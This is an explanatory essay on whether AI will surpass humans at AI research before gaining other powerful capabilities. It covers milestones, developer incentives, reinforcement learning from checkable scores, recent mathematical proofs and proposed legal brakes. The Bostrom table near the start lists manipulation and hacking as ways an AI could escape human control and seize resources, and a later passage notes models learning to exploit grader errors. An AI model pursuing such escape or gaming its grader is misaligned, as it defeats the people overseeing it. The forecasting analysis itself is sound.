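# Will AI become superhuman at AI research before it gains other powerful capabilities?

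## What does it mean for AI research skill to come first?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems: having ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and interpreting the results. The companies that build the most advanced systems now use them for part of this work, and some people there hope to hand over all of it. An AI that did this work better than the best people would be superhuman at AI R&D.

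Many other skills would matter more to people outside those companies. An AI might become superhuman at persuading voters, breaking into computers, outplanning a rival, inventing weapons or medicines, or running a business. Each of these is a power-relevant capability, a skill that its owner could use to gain influence over the world. The research-first order is the hypothesis that AI becomes superhuman at AI R&D before any of these. If that is right, whoever has the first superhuman AI researcher can use it to develop the other skills, and they may all arrive with little warning. Otherwise, societies will have to cope with superhuman hacking, for example, while people still set the pace of AI research.

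### What AI R&D consists of

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including chip design and manufacture. Much of the forecasting work leaves hardware out, because a new chip takes much longer to reach a data centre than a new algorithm does. The paper divides the work within AI companies roughly by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and build datasets.

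Suppose a team wants to know whether more geometry problems in the training data would make a model better at physics. Writing the program that selects the problems and feeds them in is coding. Research engineering includes coding, but also launching the training run on a few hundred chips, noticing overnight that it has stalled, restarting it, and checking that the apparent improvement is not a bug. The team needs research taste to decide that this experiment should get the chips ahead of forty others, and to judge whether a gain in a small model would hold in a large one.

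Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). Epoch split a task in two wherever it thought AI might take over the halves at very different times. Toner and colleagues rank the work, from lowest to highest, as engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of standard tests for engineering and conducting experiments, but none for ideation or strategy. So headlines about AI matching human researchers on a test will usually concern the part of the job that is easiest to test.

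The split between coding and taste also matters for speed. If writing and running experiments takes half of researchers' time, an AI that did it instantly would at most double their output. Choosing better experiments has no such limit. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, uses this to argue that an AI with superb judgement could more than double the pace of research even if it didn't speed up coding at all. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, replies that AI R&D consists of many different activities, and that the slow ones will hold up the rest. On both views, an AI could be superhuman at coding without being superhuman at AI R&D.

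### Bostrom's superpowers and Good's argument

The standard list of capabilities that would help an AI take control of the world is the six "cognitive superpowers" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter that names them, describes their uses as follows.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
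| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Building military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest |

Bostrom uses "intelligence amplification" to mean skill at AI R&D, including an AI's work on itself. He expected that AI systems might be very uneven, strong at one skill in the table and weak at another, so the order in which they gain these skills is worth asking about. Whether great intelligence brings great power is a separate dispute. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom likens a supercomputer and a person to a person and a mouse, when an elephant and a mouse might be the right comparison.

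The case for singling out intelligence amplification is half a century older than the book. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, called this an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes in full. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

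Good's argument assumes a machine that already beats everybody at everything, so it cannot settle which skill arrives first. But the argument depends only on the machine's ability to design better machines. The loop would still run if the machine had no skill at poetry, chess or politics. Modern versions make this explicit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from an AI that can fully automate AI development and concludes that it might produce dramatically better systems within months, on a fixed stock of computing power. None of Bostrom's other five skills improves itself so directly. Hacking, for example, does not make a brilliant hacker better at hacking or persuasion.

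An AI that is weak at AI research could still gain other skills by getting human researchers to help it. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion pointed out that an AI with overwhelming social skills could persuade them, and that one with a talent for business or theft could pay them. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom similarly holds that kinds of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at now, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. Relying on hired or deceived researchers limits the AI to their speed, so intelligence amplification is still the fastest way to gain the other skills, though not the only one.

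### Three things "first" can mean

People who say AI research skill will come first may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the *earliest crossing* sense, AI research skill comes first if AI becomes superhuman at AI R&D before it becomes superhuman at persuasion, hacking and other powerful capabilities. Even a one-week lead would count, although a lead that short would hardly matter.

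In a *long lead*, AI is superhuman at AI R&D for perhaps a year or more while humans can still beat it at other things. This would give governments time to react to automated research before they had to react to anything else. It requires that a system can be excellent at AI research and mediocre at other things, which not everyone accepts. In the comments on the critique of *AI 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably be competitive with the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. This startled the critique's author, who had understood the milestone much more narrowly. If Greenblatt is right, the milestone is so demanding that an AI will have gained most other skills by the time it reaches it.

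AI research skill could come first as a cause, meaning that AI systems doing AI R&D produce the other superhuman skills. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants found it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected that manufacturing, medicine or persuasion would each require its own expensive data and adaptation. Which view is right depends on how much data a capable system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and on how much of the progress in a field can come only from trial and error, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next.

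AI research skill can cause other powerful capabilities even if it isn't the first to become superhuman. People can use AI to speed up AI research long before it is superhuman at it. Suppose this partly automated research produces a model that out-argues every human, and a fully automated researcher arrives six months later. AI research skill would then have caused superhuman persuasion, even though it became superhuman later.

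### Superhuman compared with whom?

There is no single human level for an AI to exceed. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* explains that people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, and that an AI may be far better than them in one respect and well behind in another. Which capability comes first can also depend on which people the AI is compared with. Hardly anyone can train a language model, so an AI that can do it at all already beats the average person at AI research, whereas the average person has had a lifetime's practice at persuading others. The best experts are harder to beat in both fields, and harder to beat at research than at persuasion if research taste is slow to learn.

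The order changes again when AI is compared with a whole organisation. A single persuasive model can hold a million conversations at once, so it might overtake a campaign staff soon after it overtakes the best campaigner. But a million copies of an AI researcher would still have to share one company's chips for their experiments. OpenAI's internal levels, reported by Bloomberg, put "innovation" fourth and the work of an entire organisation fifth and last. *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's Human Level* objects that the upper levels already describe superintelligence, though OpenAI labelled the whole scale "human-level". Bostrom sets a higher bar than any of these, counting a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

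The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, considers whole sectors rather than individuals, and asks what would happen to a sector's output if its people vanished. Farm output would fall to zero, because tractors do not drive themselves to the field and decide what to plant. AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when output would no longer fall all the way to zero without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise without the people, as in chess, where a human partner is now a hindrance. Cotra says that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast. A claim about which capability comes first also has to hold up when definitions change, and it can fail in a less obvious way if its author holds AI research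 to one standard and persuasion to another.

### The milestones

Forecasters have settled on a few named milestones. The exact tests below come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The wording for the Automated Coder follows the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the wording for the next two milestones follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

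| Milestone | In plain words | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Using 1% of the computing power, the AI has the research taste of a staff all as good as its top researcher; it must also be an AC |
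| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

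The definitions of these milestones vary between sources and have changed over time. *AI 2027* used a "superhuman coder", which had to supply thirty times as many agents as the company had research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as the best of them. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* limits that milestone to carrying out experiments, not choosing them, although two of the forecasters expected the first such system to have at least the research taste of a median researcher. The newer AC has a much weaker efficiency requirement. The requirement for the SAR has also been lowered, from matching a company's best researchers sped up and multiplied thirtyfold to matching only the best researchers. TED-AI is defined even less precisely. Cotra complains that people read phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in massively different ways. Greenblatt, who defined the term in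 *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, later said that he would exclude narrow experience specific to one job, after a commenter noted that a few engineers with rare knowledge of the chip supply chain could delay the milestone long after AI had overtaken people at everything important.

The order of the milestones AC, SAR and TED-AI follows mostly from their definitions. AI research is itself a cognitive task, so an AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can also do AI research, cost aside, and TED-AI can hardly arrive before SAR. Greenblatt puts SAR "probably below" TED-AI for this sort of reason, since TED-AI also requires an AI to fix every remaining weakness, including vision. The sequence leaves open when persuasion or hacking individually becomes superhuman. Either could do so before AC without changing the order of the milestones, so the sequence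 doesn't imply that research skill comes first.

### Gap and rate

Once the thresholds are fixed, the order depends on how far each skill is from its threshold and how fast it is improving. Suppose AI research skill is 10 points below its superhuman threshold and rises 20 points a year, while persuasion is 6 points below its threshold and rises 5 points a year. Persuasion is closer, but research gets there about eight months earlier, because it needs 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 years and persuasion needs 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 years. In general, research comes first when its gap divided by its rate is smaller than the other skill's.

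Small changes to these numbers reverse the order. If research skill rises 8 points a year instead of 20, it takes 1.25 years to reach its bar, and persuasion gets to its own bar slightly sooner. The order also flips if the original rates hold but both bars drop by 5 points, from the level of the best expert to that of a very good one. Research skill then takes 0.25 years and persuasion 0.2, even though nothing about the AI has changed.

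Lifland and colleagues have done this calculation for research taste alone. They extend its recent rate of improvement in a straight line and get a SAR in the second half of 2027. A fuller version of their model gives a date five to seven months earlier, partly because it starts from a higher estimate of AI's current taste. Nobody has a common scale for taste and persuasion, so comparing skills depends on much rougher judgements about both the gap and the rate.

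The straight lines also leave out AI research's ability to speed up progress in other skills. The more it speeds them up, the less time it spends ahead of them. Suppose, using the original numbers, that the superhuman researcher arrives at 0.5 years and makes every other skill improve four times as fast. Persuasion then climbs its remaining 3.5 points at 20 points a year, so it crosses its threshold nine weeks later instead of eight months later.

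## Why do developers put automating AI research ahead of other goals?

A skill tends to improve faster when the companies with the most computing power work hardest on it. If those companies want an automated AI researcher more than an automated salesman or strategist, that is some reason to expect the researcher sooner.

### What the companies say they want

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that the company might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Altman called these goals the "core thrust of our research program".

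On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its first target, an AI research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this standard and judged for itself whether it had been met, and a system can meet it without choosing its own research questions. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the AI's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The 2028 target is a system that can advance deep learning "under human supervision", so OpenAI could meet it with an AI that is still worse than its best researchers.

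OpenAI says it wants an automated AI researcher mainly because it could make advanced AI cheaper for everyone and could also work on safety. The company adds that these reasons don't commit it to rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

Anthropic describes moving in the same direction but gives no deadline. In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its Claude models. They expect people to move gradually from writing code to reviewing it, and from running experiments to choosing them. They also say that full RSI is not inevitable, and that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

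Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has stressed using AI in other sciences. In an interview cited by Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), he talked about AI curing all diseases and solving energy problems. A company with those aims might automate AI research to help achieve them, or train its models directly on biology and physics.

All of these accounts come from the companies themselves. Independent accounts are scarce, and Perrigo (2026), in the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, introduced an October report on the subject as "a rare look".

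### Why a developer gains from AI research first

Developers can use an AI that helps with AI research themselves as soon as it works. With even an excellent AI lawyer, they would first have to persuade law firms to buy it, connect it to the firms' files and wait to hear what went wrong. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research staff was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. OpenAI's actual cost is lower, but chips that serve its researchers cannot serve paying customers at the same time, so the company evidently thinks the help is worth a lot.

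These users can also tell whether the AI did a good job. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic needed no outside expert to check the result. It would have to hire doctors to judge medical advice, and to judge persuasion it would have to recruit members of the public and measure whether they changed their minds.

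Every such session leaves a record of what the person asked for, what the AI tried and where the person corrected it. In one study, Anthropic picked out 129 moments from these records when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Anthropic did this to measure its models, and neither its account nor OpenAI's describes training on such logs. But a company that wanted to teach models research taste would want something close to this collection of real research decisions with known outcomes, and few outsiders could assemble one.

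Developers can sell the tools that help their own engineers, because every software company has engineers who do similar work. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received roughly a billion code contributions in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Anthropic cites this growth as part of a surge in code production. Contributions don't measure revenue, but they suggest a very large market. So for now, a developer that concentrates on coding doesn't have to choose between speeding up its research and earning money.

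Finally, faster research improves everything a developer makes. A better legal dataset improves the legal product, but a lab that works one and a half times as fast for two years makes three years of progress, so its legal, medical and coding products can all be a year further on. Its rivals know this too, and Favaro and Clark warn that if some developers pause, "whoever continues" could inherit the lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says in White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that companies neglect even basic safety practices because they won't risk falling behind.

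Most of these incentives are strongest for coding and engineering. Customers will pay for working code, but few need advice on which training method to try next. An engineer can see within minutes that a crash has stopped, while a lab may need months and many chips to learn that a line of research was a poor choice. The incentives therefore explain why developers would prioritize the Automated Coder better than they explain why developers would prioritize the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs excellent research taste.

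### The case that ordinary work is worth more

In the Epoch AI article, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett say they think the industry overrates research of every kind. They note that American output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research funded by private firms accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and publicly funded research perhaps as much again, so formal research explains only about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

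Labour in general is a far bigger target for automation than research. By Erdil and Barnett's estimate, 1% more labour raises American output by around 0.6%, about five times the effect of 1% more research, and the country spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. A firm also captures only part of the value of its discoveries, because others copy them. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies would make more money from agents that browse the web, operate office software and do standard white-collar work than from brilliant scientific assistants.

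Erdil and Barnett also argue that a researcher's job takes many skills besides reasoning, so an AI that could do all of it could already do most other jobs. They reviewed fourteen tasks of a medical scientist and judged that reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. This is weaker evidence about AI research than about medical research, because medical scientists handle toxic materials and prepare tissue samples, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. But the other skills Erdil and Barnett list, such as managing a long project and coordinating with a team, do apply to AI research, and AI systems would need the same skills for much office work.

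A company may seek a lead before it seeks revenue. If the biggest reward will come from automating ordinary labour, it will go to whoever has the best AI, and an automated researcher may be the quickest way to build that AI. A developer could therefore accept all the growth figures and still put AI research first. Money isn't the only reason to want the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as making safety something that companies compete on. In a sequel, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said this works better for a company in the lead, but admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

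This reply works only if automated researchers would produce a lead worth having, and Erdil and Barnett doubt that they would. Research also needs experiments, which require chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, adding more of one input alone eventually stops helping. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, and with researchers and chips given equal weight at the start, the standard economic formula implies that an unlimited supply of researchers on a fixed stock of chips would speed up research by a factor of 0.5^(0.7 ÷ (0.7 − 1)), or about five. Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

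A fivefold limit on the speedup would probably rule out the runaway process that Good imagined, but it would hardly discourage a company from automating AI research. A lab that worked five times as fast as its rivals for a year would end up about four years ahead of them. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about where AI will create value for society than as a prediction of what an AI company will do next. It would be a good prediction if the actual speedup were small, or if rivals copied each advance within weeks.

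Companies' actions so far don't settle whether automating AI research is their priority, because a developer that cared only about revenue would also build coding agents. Heavy spending on teaching models to choose AI experiments would be stronger evidence, because that skill has few buyers outside the industry.

### Brakes

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI). The proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

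Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's latest model. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best AI model already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

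Critics wanted AI development to slow much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI R&D as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement.

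OpenAI's experience last summer shows another way that restrictions can fail to slow AI research. On 7 August, the company confined its Astra model to more secure research systems after preliminary evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking skills. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra had lost, so the total hardly changed.

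On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with the support of the state's attorney general. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement (RSI), and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the bill's text, the bill would also set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models for AI R&D. Mowshowitz supports the bill and thinks it could seriously slow progress.

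A limit on the share of computing power used for AI research would work differently from a waiting period. If a lab may use a quarter of its chips for AI research and its stock grows from one million to three million, its research allowance grows from 250,000 to 750,000 unless the state lowers the limit. The other three quarters would have to go to other uses, such as serving customers, so the law would push developers towards the ordinary work that Erdil and Barnett recommend. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains that developers would also have to publish monthly, independently checked figures on how they divide computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and customers. These figures would be better evidence of developers' priorities than any mission statement.

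Other proposals go further. A package of bills introduced the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). In Congress, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban such systems until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). None of these proposals is law yet.

Even strict limits on AI development might not change the order in which AI gains capabilities. Leaving a new model unused for 60 days would not make it any worse at AI research. The wait would delay what the model could help build, including better persuaders and strategists, so it could even lengthen the time for which AI research skill is ahead. A limit on research computing is more likely to change the order, because it could slow the training of AI systems that do research while companies keep improving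 their customer products.

### How well do intentions predict the order?

OpenAI judged that it had hit a target it announced eleven months earlier. That deserves some weight, although companies tend to announce targets they already expect to meet. Effort mostly changes how fast a skill improves, and some gaps may not close no matter how hard a company tries. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case the field would need a new idea, which nobody can schedule. They think this is unlikely because every capability they can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

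Companies also get capabilities that weren't their top priority. While trying to automate AI research, OpenAI and Anthropic may both have built models that are superhuman at hacking. Altman's two targets were both about research, but OpenAI restricted Astra in August because of its possible hacking skill, a month before the company announced that it had a research intern. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, while Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's ability to choose research goals.

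## Does checkable feedback favour coding and machine learning?

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of verifiable feedback, meaning scores that a program can compute easily and reliably. AI may have improved at hacking alongside coding because a program can score both. Tests show within seconds whether new code works, and a program can check whether an attack on a practice computer succeeded. Much of AI R&D consists of writing code and trying to improve a measured score, so AI might learn it faster than persuasion or strategy, which are harder to grade.

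### Learning from a score

A language model first learns to predict text, which mostly teaches it to imitate what people have written. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) then trains it by trial and error. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a function to write, and has it produce many answers. A program scores each answer, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The developer then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the failures.

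*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented the best-known example, a Chinese model. An early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without studying any human-written solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its only rewards came from simple rules that compared final answers, ran code and checked the format. For the finished model, the developers added a final stage covering general tasks, which needed a second neural network to estimate which answers people would prefer.

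A common version of RLVR compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), four answers score 1, 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training then pushes the model towards the first and third answers and away from the others. If all four answers fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

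The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, 64 attempts give it about a 73% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^64). If exactly one of the 64 attempts works, it gets a weight of about +7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. With only four attempts, the chance of any success is 8%. If the model solves the problem only once in a thousand tries, even 64 attempts give it only a 6% chance.

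*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows how much learning depends on how often the model already succeeds. The experimenters had a model press coloured buttons in a secret order. When the model already tried the correct order 60% of the time, its success rate reached 100% within eight updates. When they changed the order to red, red, green, groups of 256 attempts contained no successes, and the model never improved. The problem also arises beyond toy tasks. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), a model made a group of four attempts at each of a set of short Python exercises, and 74% of the groups gave it nothing to learn from.

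Partial credit can help. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a model that made no progress when it had four attempts per question and had to match a reference answer exactly. Once the experimenters gave credit for each correct word, it had a usable signal within five steps. A task can also become too easy, because a group of answers that all pass is as uninformative as a group that all fail.

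*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates how many scores training can involve. It describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software tries to prove that each program is correct. At first, almost none of the model's answers earned any credit, and it averaged 0.022 on problems kept out of training. After about 200,000 automatic checks, it averaged 0.752 on its training problems. Its average on the other problems also rose, but then slipped to 0.539 by the end. At one check a day, even this modest experiment would take nearly 550 years.

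### What a score costs

The waits and costs below are rough orders of magnitude.

| What the AI produces | What scores it | Wait | Cost of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function | Unit tests, small programs that check its output | Seconds | Well under a cent |
| A faster GPU kernel, a low-level program for AI chips | Its speed, and whether its output matches a slower version's | Seconds to minutes | Cents |
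| A new training method | A small training run | Hours to days | Tens to thousands of dollars |
| A new training method | A full training run | Months | Tens of millions of dollars or more |
| A persuasive message | A survey of people before and after they read it | Hours to days | A few dollars per reader, with hundreds of readers for a reliable score |
| A political strategy | Who wins | Months to years | Nobody can rerun the contest |

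The first two rows explain why coding has improved so fast. Scoring 64 attempts at a function costs less than a dollar. Suppose instead that the AI proposes research ideas, and that testing each one takes 500 chips for a week at $2 per chip per hour. Each test costs 500 × 168 × $2 = $168,000, so a single round of learning on one problem, with 64 attempts, costs about $10.8 million.

Checkable feedback strongly favours the Automated Coder's work, but not AI research as a whole. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to learn from large experiments, and a full training run costs far more than a persuasion trial. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields in which a program can check answers, but it doesn't list choosing experiments.

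Persuasion scores are noisy because some readers are easier to persuade than others. But training averages over many attempts, so random errors often slow learning without preventing it. Consistent errors can do more damage, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly scores highly. Political strategy has the worst feedback, so the argument that checkable feedback favours coding and machine learning is strong there. An AI can practise on simulated elections, but it would take a real election to test whether the simulation was accurate.

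### Mathematics as a test case

If this argument is right about how much checkable feedback matters, mathematics should be one of the first fields where AI overtakes people. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language and have a proof assistant such as Lean check every step, which is more reliable feedback than any other field has.

That prediction came true in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and another model took 17 more to translate it into Lean and check it. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof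 of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers checked it within about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct.

Finding these proofs took far more resources than checking them, and an AI can be wrong millions of times when its errors are this easy to detect. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives as saying the Navier–Stokes solution cost "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents generated across all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) reports that one independent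 program checked the exported Riemann proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds.

AI also checked two famous human proofs. Dozens of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic notes that mathematicians had expected this to take years. The company Axiom did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 24 days and found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair. Neither project aimed to discover new theorems. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn a great deal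 from Claude's version about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

These successes fit the argument but do not show that checkable feedback caused them. Mathematics also needs no laboratory and has a huge written record, which may have helped. OpenAI did not explain in its account how it trained the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Theoretical physics is a good comparison because it has most of the same advantages, but a correct calculation is a smaller part of the job.

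*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists, each with a numerical answer that nobody could guess. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of them for about $2.30 each. The graders at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but the physicists rechecked them and found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

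Yet in October 2026 Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by AI agents working alone, whereas agents had already solved major open problems in mathematics. They point out that a physicist reaches a checkable calculation only late in a project, after building a theory and finding a good question to ask of it. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find dull, and rarely switch to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues couldn't measure either weakness, and say that other physicists may have had different experiences. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, also warns that a calculation can give the right number while the argument behind it is invalid.

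The contrast between the two fields supports the claim that checkability matters, although the 50 physics problems were also much easier than the great open problems of either field. It gives less support to the claim that AI will become superhuman at AI research before it gains other powerful capabilities. Mathematics is not one of Bostrom's six superpowers, so AI can master it first without contradicting that claim. But hacking is one of the six, and it is easier to check than most AI research.

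### Research taste

People still chose what to work on in most of these projects. OpenAI's staff picked the problems. When about 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng gave occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

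However, AI did more than carry out people's ideas. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea in the proof and admits he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. Checkable feedback can evidently reward originality when the original idea leads to something a program can check. The same applies to an AI researcher's idea for a faster optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, because a training run will show whether it works. The decision to spend six months on optimisers instead of better data is harder to score, because nobody sees what six months of work on data would have produced.

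Labs can make research taste easier to train by testing ideas on small models first, though they risk choosing tricks that stop working on large ones. They can also reuse finished experiments. A lab with 10,000 of them could show a model two proposals, ask which did better, and score the reply instantly. Anthropic's 129 records of researchers' wrong turns are a small collection of this kind. A model trained this way might learn to recognise what worked on last year's systems, and only new experiments would show whether its taste was still good.

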